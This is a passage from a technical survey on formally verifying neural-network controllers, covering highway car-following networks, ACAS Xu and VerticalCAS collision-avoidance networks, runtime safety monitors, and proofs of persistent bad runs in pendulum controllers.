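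NCubeV took 3.6 hours to search all the two-car states in the invariant, and it returned 14,917 counterexample regions. To see whether these violations could cause accidents, Prebet and colleagues started simulator runs from sample states in the regions. They recorded 538 crashes in the default simulator, and braking could have prevented all of them. When they made the car ahead do an emergency stop, they recorded 3,593 crashes.

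Most of the regions produced no crash. This is unsurprising because the proof rules out any action that could lead to a collision in the worst case, which does not happen in most runs. The car ahead may brake gently or not at all, and the network may correct its mistake at the next decision.

The 538 crashes are the most informative because they happened in the simulator where the network had a perfect record. They require only an unusual starting state, not unusual behaviour from the car ahead. The simulator itself registered the collisions, so they don't depend on the formal model being right.

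Prebet and colleagues also ran 1,000 ordinary tests with random starting states inside the invariant. This time the car ahead made emergency stops, the follower's brakes delivered only the minimum in the specification, and the network crashed 996 times. Anyone who had thought to test an emergency stop would have seen the problem within a few runs, without a verifier. But the results from the default simulator looked perfect, so there was no obvious reason to try one.

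### Training on emergency stops

One remedy is to train the network on emergency stops. For a second network, Prebet and colleagues changed the simulated traffic so that in every decision round a car had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop, which it then continued. At that rate, a car has less than a 1 in 600 chance of getting through 40 rounds without one. They also started 80% of the training runs inside the invariant, where a crash is avoidable. Verification time can grow exponentially with network size, so they used only two layers of 16 neurons. To simplify the task further, they assumed that both cars always brake at 5 metres per second squared.

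The replacement network had no crashes in 1,000 runs with emergency stops. Prebet and colleagues then used NCubeV to check it in traffic of two to five cars, including the one it controlled. They assumed that each car further ahead drives faster than the one behind it, so that the extra cars would not force the car directly ahead into a collision. After 1.9 hours, NCubeV had returned 11,059 counterexample regions. Runs started from these regions produced 4,852 crashes in the default simulator and 8,713 with emergency stops.

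The replacement network was clearly better in ordinary tests with emergency stops, but the drop from 14,917 regions to 11,059 does not measure the size of that improvement. The number of regions depends on how finely a network divides up its inputs, and the two analyses covered different numbers of cars and different brakes. Regions can also vary widely in size, and the count does not show how often a car would enter one.

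The network probably had a clean record because of where the tests began. Highway-env rarely produced starting states inside the invariant, so Prebet and colleagues had to thin out the traffic to get enough of them, which probably left the cars further apart than usual. The tests are therefore evidence only about similar starting states, whereas NCubeV searched every state in the invariant, including those in which a fast car is closing on a slow one with barely enough room to stop.

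### Where the faults came from

Prebet and colleagues traced the original network's failures to three features of the simulator, highway-env. The most important is probably that it controls the other cars with the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula physicists devised to study congestion. Cars that follow this model rarely brake hard, so the network almost never encountered an emergency stop in training and was not rewarded for preparing for one.

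The simulator also gave the network's car full braking power every time, although the specification allowed it to be lower. In the illustration above, if the follower can always brake at 5 metres per second squared instead of 3, the distance needed for idling falls from 95 metres to 35. A network trained only with full braking power can therefore learn to follow at 40 metres, which is safe in its simulator but far too close under the specification.

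The third feature is the narrow range of starting states. Prebet and colleagues inferred this because NCubeV found many starting states that led to crashes in the default simulator. They did not test the three explanations separately. The second round of training changed the traffic, the starting states, the braking assumption and the network size at once, so nobody can tell from it how much each contributed.

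Another highway-env setting, the minimum speed, had caused trouble before. Vu (2025) tested networks on a three-lane highway in the thesis *Simulation and Code Generation for Validation and Verification of Formal B Models*, which includes the experiments that inspired the ABZ case study. With the default reward, only 45.4% of runs were free of crashes. Doubling the penalty for a collision raised this to 78.5%, and adding hand-written safety rules raised it to 97.4%. In almost all the remaining crashes, the car was already choosing "slower" but ran into an even slower car ahead. By default, the car could not drive below 20 metres per second.

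When the limit was lowered slightly, to 19 metres per second, the car sometimes dropped behind all the other traffic and drove alone, which avoided collisions but was not the intended behaviour. Vu later allowed speeds down to zero and increased the reward for speed, and the networks then completed 93% and 98% of runs without a crash, even with no safety rules. These faults were so common that ordinary simulation was enough to expose them. Simulation could not expose faults in the networks of Prebet and colleagues, which had no crashes in 1,000 runs.

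### When the model and the simulator disagree

Some of the replacement network's crashes seemed to contradict the proof. In 181 of its crashes in the default simulator, and 40 of those with emergency stops, the car would have crashed even if it had braked as hard as it could from the start. All these runs began inside the invariant, where braking is supposed to be enough to prevent a crash.

The cause was the way highway-env calculates motion. It advances time in small steps using Euler's method, a simple approximation. In the method's basic form, a car keeps its starting speed throughout each step, so a braking car travels slightly too far. Over a complete stop, the error is half the initial speed multiplied by the length of a step. For a car at 30 metres per second and ten steps per second, that is 1.5 metres. If the car ahead is slower, its error is smaller, so the gap closes slightly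 more than it should. If the follower had only just enough room to stop, the simulator registers a crash.

These crashes disappeared with finer time steps, but the crashes caused by the network's own choices almost always remained. The affected runs also make up less than 4% of the replacement's crashes in the default simulator and less than 0.5% of those with emergency stops. Coarse time steps therefore do not account for the main result.

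In this case the formal model was right, because real cars move continuously. A formal model may not always be right, and Prebet and colleagues acknowledge that they consistently treated theirs as correct and the simulator as wrong. They ask, for instance, whether they should have changed the meaning of the networks' actions or built a different model to fit the simulator. They justify their choice by the written specification, which many projects don't have.

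The original network's 538 crashes in the default simulator would stand even if the model were badly wrong, but the number of counterexample regions depends heavily on the model, as the difference between 95 and 35 metres shows. The analysis will flag sensible driving as unsafe if the assumed brakes are too weak, and miss dangerous driving if they are too strong.

The distance condition has independent support. It closely matches the following-distance rule in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of driving rules that the ABZ specification recommends. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) modelled those rules as a control envelope and proved that every controller within it avoids collisions.

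### The result with runtime monitors

The formula that exposed the original network can also protect it, if a runtime monitor applies it to each action. Prebet and colleagues tried two versions. One, called VeriPhy, replaces a forbidden action with braking. The other, Justified Speculative Control, chooses whichever allowed action the network scores highest. They tested both in 1,000 runs that started inside the invariant:

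| | Network alone | Replaced by braking | Best allowed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default traffic: average reward | 17.63 | 16.72 | 17.63 |
| Default traffic: crashes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency stops: average reward | 5.44 | 16.47 | 16.47 |
| Emergency stops: crashes | 99.6% | 0% | 0% |

Both monitors prevented every crash. The one that replaced forbidden actions with braking reduced the reward by about 5% in default traffic, where the emergency stops it guarded against were rare. The one that chose the best allowed action did not measurably reduce the reward, perhaps because it could let the car idle where the other monitor would brake.

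Prebet and colleagues describe the crashes as provably avoided, which is true in the model but too strong a claim for the simulator. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer designed Justified Speculative Control to also check that the world is behaving as the model predicts. When it isn't, the proof no longer applies and the learned controller may choose any action. Highway-env departed from the model so often that this check would have switched off the protection in most states, so Prebet and colleagues checked only whether the current state was inside the invariant. They also had to loosen the speed limits in the check, because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside the permitted range. The zeros in the table are therefore very good test results, but the monitor's proof covers slightly different physics from the simulator's.

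Other teams tested monitors on networks trained to drive badly, which is a harder test. Vu rewarded a network for speed, lane changes and collisions, and 0.5% of its runs on three lanes were free of crashes. A monitor based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety raised this to 98.7%, while the earlier hand-written rules with fixed distances raised it to 23.9%. In most of the remaining crashes with the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety monitor, the car was driving at top speed and needed more distance to stop than it could see.

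In *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues used the networks supplied with the ABZ case study. They counted 210 crashes in 400 runs without a monitor, 200 of them by networks trained to crash, and one crash in 800 runs with a monitor. That crash again happened because of limited observations, as the simulator reports only the four nearest vehicles in front, and on three lanes these did not include the car directly ahead until it was too late. Bombarda and colleagues also note that stopping may take more than the 200 metres the car can observe. At 40 metres per second, braking at 3 metres per second squared, it would need 267 metres to stop for a stationary obstacle. Prebet and colleagues' proof does not cover this danger because they assume that the controller always has the position of the car ahead.

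The choice of property also affects how much a monitor protects. *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking*, a FOMAAD paper by Tran, Hasegawa and colleagues, describes a monitor for the same case study. The monitor tries the network's actions in order of preference and accepts the first one that keeps the time to collision at 2 seconds or more until the next check. The time to collision is the gap divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. It is infinite for two cars at equal speed, however small the gap, so a monitor that checks only this measure can accept a gap too short for an emergency stop. Tran and colleagues report that the monitor effectively prevented collisions in highway-env, but Prebet and colleagues found that emergency stops are rare there.

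### A car that stopped on an empty road

Bombarda and colleagues also found a fault unrelated to collisions. The network supplied for normal single-lane driving had no crashes in 100 runs, but it slowed to a stop when it detected no car ahead. They noticed this by watching it drive, and extended their runs from 40 seconds to 100 to measure the effect. The car covered just under a kilometre on average, about 10 metres per second.

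The most cautious monitor made the car slow down whenever the gap was too short for a car at top speed to stop behind a stationary one. The car again avoided a crash but made even less progress, covering only 80 metres in 100 seconds. A different monitor, which also made the car speed up when it had plenty of room, raised the distance to 1.44 kilometres.

This is a real example of the missing requirement described earlier. The specification's safety requirement was to avoid collisions, so a controller that stopped on an empty highway would pass Prebet and colleagues' proof.

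## Networks that replace the tables of an airborne collision-avoidance system

One of the most widely used test cases for neural network verification is a set of networks that imitate ACAS X, the successor to the collision-alert system that large commercial aircraft carry today. The networks learned from a table rather than by trial and error. Engineers first filled the table with the best advice they had computed for millions of situations, then trained the networks to reproduce it in far less memory. Although the engineers knew the intended advice in advance, the networks still contained faults. Teuber and colleagues exhaustively analysed eight such networks. They proved two safe under stated assumptions and found that the other six can give advice that leads to an avoidable near collision.

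### From a decision problem to a table to a network

ACAS X has several versions. ACAS Xa, for large crewed aircraft, gives pilots instructions to climb or descend. ACAS Xu, for uncrewed aircraft, gives remote pilots instructions to turn. Both aim to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet (about 150 metres) of each other horizontally and 100 feet (30 metres) vertically.

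Once a second, ACAS Xu selects one of five advisories: a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second), or Clear of Conflict, which means no action is needed. It selects the advisory based on the intruder's distance, direction and heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the previous advisory, and τ, the number of seconds until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

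The designers treated this as a Markov decision process, a problem in which each action leads to various next states with known probabilities. They assigned a reward R(s, a) to each advisory a in each state s, with penalties for near collisions and unnecessary alerts. A computer then scored every advisory by repeating the update

Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, T is the probability of reaching each one, and the maximum is the score of the best advisory a′ available there. All scores start at zero and converge as the update is repeated. This method is called dynamic programming. The finished system issues the advisory with the highest score.

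Reinforcement learning by trial also aims for a high expected return, but it learns only from the states its episodes visit. Dynamic programming avoids this thin coverage by updating every state on a grid, so a rare encounter gets as much computation as a common one. However, the reward still weighs collisions against alerts, and the quality of the advice depends on how accurate the assumed probabilities are. Teuber and colleagues note that earlier researchers had already shown that the original ACAS X proposal was unsafe, before any network replaced its table.

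The ACAS Xu table covers 120 million states and fills more than 2 gigabytes, while older certified aircraft computers need something smaller than about 120 megabytes. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) compressed the table by using supervised learning to train a network to reproduce its scores. An error does most harm if it changes which advisory ranks first, so they penalised the network more heavily for scoring the best advisory too low or another one too high. A single 2.4-megabyte network gave the same advisory as the table in 98% of the table's states.

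The other 2% amounts to about 2.4 million states. Some errors arise because a ReLU network is continuous and cannot exactly reproduce the jumps in the table. For example, the table lowered the score of Clear of Conflict by 15 points or more if an alert was under way and the aircraft were on course to pass within 4,000 feet. The penalty stopped abruptly at the edge of that region, and the networks reproduced the edge badly. Julian and colleagues fixed this by training the networks without the penalty and applying it to the output afterwards. Small errors also shift the boundaries at which the best advisory changes, and the training data does not constrain the network between grid points.

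A network's advice can differ from the table's without being worse. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the single network had near collisions in 0.0127% and the table in 0.0155%, which Julian and colleagues attribute to the network's smoother interpolation. But the network took 50 times as long as the table to compute advice, so they replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of τ. Networks of this kind became the standard test case.

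### Checking one piece of advice at a time

In 2017, Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties of 45 ACAS Xu networks, each with 300 ReLUs. One property was that a network never advises Clear of Conflict when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, and Reluplex proved it for all 42 networks tested. For another property, it found a state in which a network's advice differed from the table's. Simulations had already revealed that discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues planned to remove it by retraining.

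A third property failed on 35 networks. It required that Clear of Conflict never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so after advising a turn they may rank Clear of Conflict last even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues judged this acceptable, which meant the property was too strict.

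Proving all ten properties would still not show that the aircraft stay apart. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) checked a property that would show this. It used VerticalCAS, a simplified open-source imitation of an early version of ACAS Xa. VerticalCAS has nine networks of 270 ReLUs, one for each previous advisory, and nine possible advisories, such as "do not climb" or "climb at least 1,500 feet per minute". In VerticalCAS, τ is the time until horizontal separation is lost.

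Suppose an aircraft is climbing at speed v when it receives advice to climb faster. If it accelerates at a, then after t seconds it has risen by

h = v·t + a·t² / 2

until it reaches the advised speed and continues at a steady rate. An advisory is safe if following it keeps the intruder out of the near-collision zone that moves with the aircraft. This test is stricter than necessary, because a later advisory can correct a bad one. Julian and colleagues therefore called an advisory "safeable" if it is safe already or if, one second later, the strongest available climb or descent would still prevent a near collision. A network that gives a safeable advisory whenever one exists will avoid every intruder that starts in the safeable region. The rule is a control envelope, like the one for the following car.

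The boundaries of these regions are curved, so Julian and colleagues replaced them with straight segments that slightly enlarged the unsafe side. They split the result into 42,032 Reluplex queries, of which 3,957 returned a counterexample. About two thirds of the counterexamples were Clear of Conflict advisories, some given when a collision was imminent.

Many counterexamples lay on the boundary between two advisories, and these are harder to attribute to errors in the network. In some encounters, the states where climbing is unsafe and those where descending is unsafe meet at a single point. To pass the check, the network would have to switch between the two advisories at exactly that point. Julian and colleagues concede that no network will do this in every situation, and propose a looser check that covers only states with at least two safeable advisories.

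### Following encounters forwards

In 2019, Julian and Kochenderfer instead computed the reachable set of the closed loop. They trained smaller VerticalCAS networks, with 125 ReLUs each, for intruders in level flight. The networks' advice matched the table's 94.9% of the time.

The researchers divided the states into 653,600 boxes and used a verifier called ReluVal to find every advisory that a network could give in each box. They began with all the boxes at τ = 40 seconds, when the system starts issuing alerts. For each box and each possible advisory, they calculated where the aircraft could be one second later and marked every box that overlapped with the result. They repeated this second by second, adding intruders that might appear from above or below. The marked set stopped changing 29 seconds after τ reached zero. It contained no near collision, so the system is safe indefinitely under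 the assumptions of the analysis.

One assumption is that the pilot accelerates at close to the nominal rate, which is 12 to 13 feet per second squared for most advisories. The proof still worked when the actual rate differed from this by up to 5 feet per second squared. At that limit, the smallest vertical separation was 101 feet, just above the required 100. The proof failed when the difference was 6.

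The proof also failed when the pilot could take three seconds to respond. If the intruder is slightly above, the network advises a descent, but a pilot who is still following earlier advice may climb past the intruder. The network may then reverse its advice, and the pilot again responds late. Julian and Kochenderfer restored the proof by blocking a second reversal.

They also proved a horizontal system safe, with the aircraft at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185. This took 227 processor-hours. The proof failed if turn rates varied slightly, if both aircraft had the same speed, or if position measurements could be wrong by 5%. Because the method overestimates the reachable set, a failed proof does not show that the system is unsafe.

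### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove the 300-ReLU networks safe at all operating speeds. They started from the collisions and worked backwards. For each way two aircraft can come within 500 feet of each other, they calculated exactly where the aircraft must have been a second earlier. They kept only the positions from which the networks would have issued the advisory that led there, and repeated the step. If a sequence of these positions goes back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, it describes a complete flight from an ordinary start to a collision. If every sequence ends before reaching that distance, no such flight exists.

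Bak and Tran rounded each state to a point on a grid before passing it to a network. This leaves finitely many inputs, so a computer can find what the network would advise by running it on each one, whatever the network's size. Because rounding changes the system, a proof covers only the rounded version, but a counterexample can be replayed without rounding to check whether it also occurs in the original system.

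The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and aircraft flown by the original networks collided too. The collisions occurred even with perfect sensors, immediate and exact turns, and an intruder that flew straight. In one case, the intruder was catching up from behind and the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path, but the networks turned it back into that path.

Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. When Bak and Tran considered only aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe in about 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second, they again found a collision when using the original networks.

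Random simulation finds some of these collisions, but rarely. Bak and Tran recorded about 17 collisions per 1.5 million runs when the aircraft flew at the same altitude, and about one per 21 million when their altitudes were converging. In 150 million same-altitude runs, no aircraft that collided was flying faster than 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second.

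### Every counterexample region in the vertical networks

Julian and colleagues' safe-region study returned at most one counterexample per query and used approximate boundaries, which can raise false alarms. Teuber and colleagues addressed both limitations with the Mosaic algorithm, which their tool NCubeV implements. They applied it to VerticalCAS networks with 270 ReLUs, using a control envelope for ACAS X that other researchers had already proved safe. VerSAILLE, the step also used for the following car, converted the envelope into a verification query about the networks.

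This envelope, like the car's, contains squared terms, which NCubeV has to approximate with straight lines. A car's stopping distance shows how this can raise false alarms. At a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared, the distance is v²/10 metres. For speeds between 0 and 30 metres per second, the straight line 3v never falls below this curve, so a verifier can use the line without missing a danger. But at 20 metres per second the line gives 60 metres, although the car stops in 40. A controller that accepts a gap of 50 metres at that speed would be flagged as unsafe even though the car can stop in time. Several shorter lines would reduce this error but not remove it.

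Mosaic first encloses each curve between straight lines. It then divides the inputs into non-overlapping tiles, each with its own set of linear conditions, and passes each tile to an ordinary verifier. For one of the networks, this took about 19,000 queries, whereas listing every combination of conditions could have produced 39 trillion.

The verifier returns regions in which the network may break the rule. Within each region the network is a single linear function, so Mosaic can replace the ReLUs with that function. This leaves the exact curved condition with only a few unknowns, and a general-purpose solver can decide whether any state in the region violates it. For the network used after "do not climb", the check using only the straight-line approximation produced counterexamples. The exact check showed that all of them were false alarms, which completed the proof.

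Teuber and colleagues covered intruders in level flight up to 8,000 feet above or below the aircraft, with 6 to 40 seconds left before the loss of horizontal separation:

| Previous advisory | Result | Counterexample regions | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | none | 0.35 |
| Do not descend | safe | none | 0.28 |
| Descend at least 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 |
| Climb at least 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 |
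| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 |

In one counterexample, the aircraft has been told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, and the network then changes the advice to a descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute. A near collision follows six seconds later, although different advice would have prevented it.

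A late reversal is dangerous because the aircraft may not have time to gain enough separation in the new direction. Suppose it is climbing at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, and is level with an intruder that will arrive in six seconds. If it keeps climbing, it will be 150 feet above the intruder by then, which is enough. If it reverses at a third of the acceleration of gravity, it needs almost five seconds to reach the advised rate of descent. By then it is back at its original height, and when the intruder arrives it is only about 33 feet below.

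The two proofs leave out Clear of Conflict, the advisory behind most of the counterexamples in the safe-region study. They also apply only if the intruder flies level. When Teuber and colleagues partially searched cases with climbing and descending intruders, they found counterexamples for these two networks as well.

### Why some analyses prove safety and others refute it

Two more studies help to explain the mixed results. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, proved ten encounters safe using five of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, ran random simulations with the same set of networks, some of them with a turning intruder. The formal analyses of whole encounters differ in several ways:

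| Analysis | ReLUs per network | Response to advice | Intruder | Starting states | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Julian and Kochenderfer, vertical | 125 | acceleration may vary within limits | level flight | start of alerts | safe |
| Julian and Kochenderfer, horizontal | 125 | exact turns | straight, one fixed speed | start of alerts | safe |
| Manzanas Lopez and colleagues | 300 | exact turns | same altitude, fixed speed | ten limited sets | safe |
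| Bak and Tran | 300 | exact turns | straight, any speed | anywhere beyond 60,760 ft | collisions |
| Teuber and colleagues | 270 | at least a minimum acceleration | level flight | anywhere in the invariant | 2 safe, 6 unsafe |

The networks that Manzanas Lopez and colleagues proved safe are among those that Bak and Tran found to cause collisions. Both results can be correct, because each of the ten proofs covers only a limited area of starting positions. The results also depend on speed. When Bak and Tran repeated their search at the fixed speeds that Julian and Kochenderfer had used, they found the rounded system safe even with the larger networks.

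The two papers' conflicting results for the vertical networks may be due to the different states they covered. Julian and Kochenderfer followed encounters from the first alert, so they examined only situations that the networks' own advice could lead to. Teuber and colleagues examined every state in the invariant, paired with every previous advisory. Some of these pairs may never occur in flight, for example because the network might not have advised the earlier climb. The reversal that leads to a near collision could start from such a pair. The networks also differ in size and training, so the two papers are not enough to determine which difference explains the disagreement.

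Starting anywhere in the invariant is a more demanding test than starting at the first alert. If a sensor error or a pilot's late response takes the aircraft to a state it would not otherwise reach, the proof still applies as long as that state lies inside the invariant. A proof that starts at the first alert covers such disturbances only if the analysts modelled them.

The intruder's behaviour also has a large effect. In Sheikhi and Bak's simulations with random positions, headings and speeds, 0.0008% of runs ended in a collision when the intruder flew straight, compared with 0.04% to 0.06% when it turned steadily, at least 50 times as many. A faster intruder that steers towards the aircraft can always force a collision, so no network can be proved safe without assuming some limit on the intruder's behaviour.

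### How large a network exhaustive analysis can handle

As of 2024, the largest networks that Teuber and colleagues had verified over their whole input range had 270 ReLUs. In 2025, Prebet and colleagues used NCubeV to check two driving networks, the larger of which had 512 ReLUs. Tools that check local robustness sometimes handle hundreds of thousands, but they examine only a tiny neighbourhood of one input.

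The ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs each, were still a standard test in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) included the original ten properties, which make 186 separate problems. These properties are open-loop. The original Reluplex runs on them took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

Calculating how often a property fails is harder still. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) compared methods that put upper and lower bounds on this probability for one of the ten properties. One method, which repeatedly splits the problem into cases, ran out of time on every ACAS Xu network tested. To save time, the paper's comparison also skipped regions smaller than 10⁻⁵, which could contain rare failures.

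Dividing the inputs into boxes, or rounding them to a grid, makes the size of the network less important, but the number of boxes multiplies with each additional input. Julian and Kochenderfer needed 74 million boxes for their horizontal system, even with both speeds fixed. Allowing for sensor error made ReluVal's part of the work about a hundred times slower. Sheikhi and Bak concluded in 2023 that the full closed-loop problem for the original ACAS Xu networks, with all speeds and starting positions, was probably beyond the tools then available.

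*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a way to use such a network without proving all of it correct. A verifier compares the network with the original table, box by box, and the aircraft keeps the table's entries for the boxes where the two might disagree. For a system like VerticalCAS, the table has about four million states for each previous advisory, so the verifier must run many small checks. The combined system gives only advice consistent with the table, so it also reproduces any unsafe advice the table contains.

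## Controllers with high average scores and provably bad runs

The collision-avoidance studies all began with a written rule, such as keeping aircraft 500 feet apart. *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (Cyranka, Church and Lessard, 2023) begins with the controller's score instead. It takes controllers that earn high average returns on two standard benchmark tasks, searches for the starting states from which each one scores worst, and proves that many of these bad runs exist. One controller, meant to balance a pendulum upright, spins it forever from some starting states, even in the simulator used for its training.

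### How an average hides a failure

Suppose a controller scores 0 from 1% of its starting states and 100 from all the others. Its mean score is 0.99 × 100 = 99. A controller that scores 99 from every starting state has the same mean and never fails.

In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) found a much rarer failure in CartPole, a benchmark in which the controller pushes a cart to keep a pole balanced on it. The reward is one point per step, up to 500, until the pole falls or the cart leaves its track, so any failure before step 500 lowers the score. They selected six controllers with average returns of at least 490, all of them decision trees, which choose an action through a series of yes-or-no comparisons. An analysis of their reachable sets could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps, and the team found actual failing runs for two. The other four may still be safe, because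 the analysis overestimates the reachable set and sometimes ran out of memory.

One of those two trees failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. These failures lower the mean return by at most 500 × 12 / 10⁸ = 0.00006 points, and a test of 1,000 episodes has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including one.

Averages are especially uninformative in chaotic systems, where tiny differences between starting states grow quickly. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes two runs under identical controls, one that reaches the goal and one that fails.

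### The tasks and the controllers

In the pendulum task, the controller applies a limited torque to swing a pendulum up and hold it there. The state consists of the angle θ, measured from upright, and the angular speed ω. The reward at each step is

r = −θ² − 0.1ω² − 0.001a²

where a is the torque. A pendulum at rest upright earns 0, the maximum, and one hanging straight down loses π², or about 9.87, per step. An episode lasts 200 steps of 0.05 seconds.

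The other task is cartpole swing-up, where the pole starts near the bottom and the cart must swing it up and then balance it. The reward at each step is cos θ, and an episode lasts 500 steps of 0.01 seconds.

Cyranka and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train deep networks with layers of 400 and 300 neurons. They then fitted simpler controllers to the deep networks' actions and tuned them to raise the average return. Some of these were networks of 10 or 25 neurons, and others were short formulas. They also tested a pendulum formula published by Landajuela and colleagues:

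a = −7.08 sin θ − (13.39 sin θ + 3.12ω) / cos θ + 0.27

Engineers often prefer such formulas for critical uses because people can read them. This one had an average return of −150, almost the same as the deep network's −149.

### From a bad run to a proof

The search for bad runs uses an evolutionary algorithm. It simulates runs from a batch of starting states, keeps the ones that led to the largest penalties, picks new states near those and repeats. For the pendulum, the penalty is the reward with its sign reversed.

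If part of a bad run almost returns to where it began, there may be a periodic orbit nearby, which is a run that repeats itself exactly and so never ends. Let g be the simulator's rule for one step, including the controller's action. An orbit of m states satisfies

x₂ = g(x₁), x₃ = g(x₂), …, x₁ = g(x_m)

with an adjustment of 2π for each full turn of the pendulum. Moving everything to one side gives a single equation, G(x) = 0, where x lists all m states. Newton's method, a standard way of solving equations, then adjusts all the states together until G(x) is almost zero.

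A computed result of almost zero is not a proof, because the computer rounds numbers during the calculation. Interval arithmetic accounts for the rounding by replacing each number with an interval that is certain to contain it. With three decimals, 1/3 becomes the interval from 0.333 to 0.334. Multiplying that by 3 gives the interval from 0.999 to 1.002, which contains the exact answer, 1.

The proof also needs a fixed-point theorem. If a function T maps a closed region into itself and shrinks the distance between any two points by at least a fixed factor, then exactly one point in the region stays where it is under T. The equation x² − 2 = 0 shows how this helps. No computer can store all the decimals of its solution, √2, but we can start from the approximation 1.414 and define

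T(x) = x − 0.35 · (x² − 2)

T leaves x unchanged exactly when x² = 2. Between 1.404 and 1.424, the slope of T is 1 − 0.7x, which lies between 0.003 and 0.018, so T shrinks distances more than 50-fold. T moves 1.414 by only about 0.0002. It therefore maps the interval into itself, and x² = 2 must have a solution within 0.0003 of 1.414.

Cyranka and colleagues do the same with T(x) = x − A·G(x), where a matrix A replaces 0.35. Suppose T moves the candidate orbit by at most Y and, in a region around the candidate, multiplies the distance between any two points by at most Z, with Z below 1. Then a true orbit lies within Y / (1 − Z) of the candidate, as long as the region extends at least that far. Interval arithmetic gives values of Y and Z that hold despite rounding errors.

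Sometimes this fails because a run circles forever without exactly repeating a state. A clock hand that advances 50 degrees per step returns to its starting point after 36 steps, but one that advances by an irrational fraction of a turn never does. In such cases the team treated the time step as another unknown and proved that an orbit exists for a time step very close to the intended one.

They also proved that some non-periodic runs are bad, by running the simulator on intervals instead of numbers. The intervals widen as the run goes on, and one run of 1,000 steps needed 163-bit precision, about three times the usual 53. *The Evolution of Computer-Assisted Proof In Analysis* (2026) attributes part of this widening to the way interval arithmetic treats repeated appearances of a variable as independent. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, it puts x − x between −1 and 1. For the deep network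 on the cartpole task, the intervals became too wide to prove the scores of long runs. The widening affects periodic orbits less because each state in the list has its own interval, which passes through g only once.

### What the proof adds to a plotted run

A plot covers a limited time, so it cannot show whether a bad run lasts forever. Many bad runs end, including one in which the pendulum swings for almost 18 seconds before it balances. A longer simulation cannot settle the question either. A computer can store only finitely many numbers, so any deterministic simulation that stays within bounds must eventually repeat itself, even if the exact run would not. The proof rules out the possibility that the repetition is only a result of this limit.

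It does not rule out the time step as the cause, because the theorem is about the simulator's step-by-step equations and not about continuous motion. Coarse steps had already produced false crashes in the highway study. For the Landajuela formula, though, Cyranka and colleagues proved orbits at several step sizes and with two versions of Euler's method. The explicit version updates the angle using the old speed, and the semi-implicit version uses the new one. Multiplying the number of steps in each orbit by the step size gives the time per turn:

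| Time step | Explicit | Semi-implicit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 s | 1.66 s | 2.02 s |
| 0.005 s | 1.79 s | 1.99 s |
| 0.0025 s | 1.80 s | 1.90 s |
| 0.001 s | 1.84 s | 1.87 s |

The values in the two columns get closer as the step shrinks, which suggests that a continuously moving pendulum would spin too. All 100 plotted runs of this formula reached the upright position in the training simulator, which used the semi-implicit version with steps of 0.05 seconds, so the coarse time step seems to have hidden the fault.

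The evidence for the other formulas is weaker. The team proved periodic orbits for ten of its own formulas, but only one has them in the training simulator. The other nine have them only with the explicit version, which tends to add energy to swinging systems, so some of these orbits may be artefacts.

The theorem also does not show that nearby runs converge to the orbit. If they do not, the orbit affects practically no starting states. Cyranka and colleagues argue that the orbits they found must be stable, because otherwise the simulated runs would have drifted away before the search could detect the orbits. Their plots support this for the Landajuela formula.

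At least one of the bad runs they list is unstable, however. The worst pendulum return in their comparison is −9,869.6 over 1,000 steps, which is −1,000π², the score of a pendulum that hangs motionless throughout. The controller's formula gives zero torque in that state but pushes the pendulum further once it starts to swing, so the slightest nudge would end the bad run.

### Which controllers had bad runs

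The pendulum controllers had similar average returns in training conditions, but switching to the explicit version of Euler's method separated them:

| Pendulum controller | Average return, training simulator | Average return, explicit version | Periodic orbits proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landajuela formula | −150 | −703 | yes, outside the training simulator |
| Formula tuned by gradient | −207 | −604 | yes, including the training simulator |
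| Formula tuned by evolutionary search | −165 | −659 | yes, explicit version only |
| 10-neuron network | −157 | −304 | none |
| Deep network | −149 | −138 | none |

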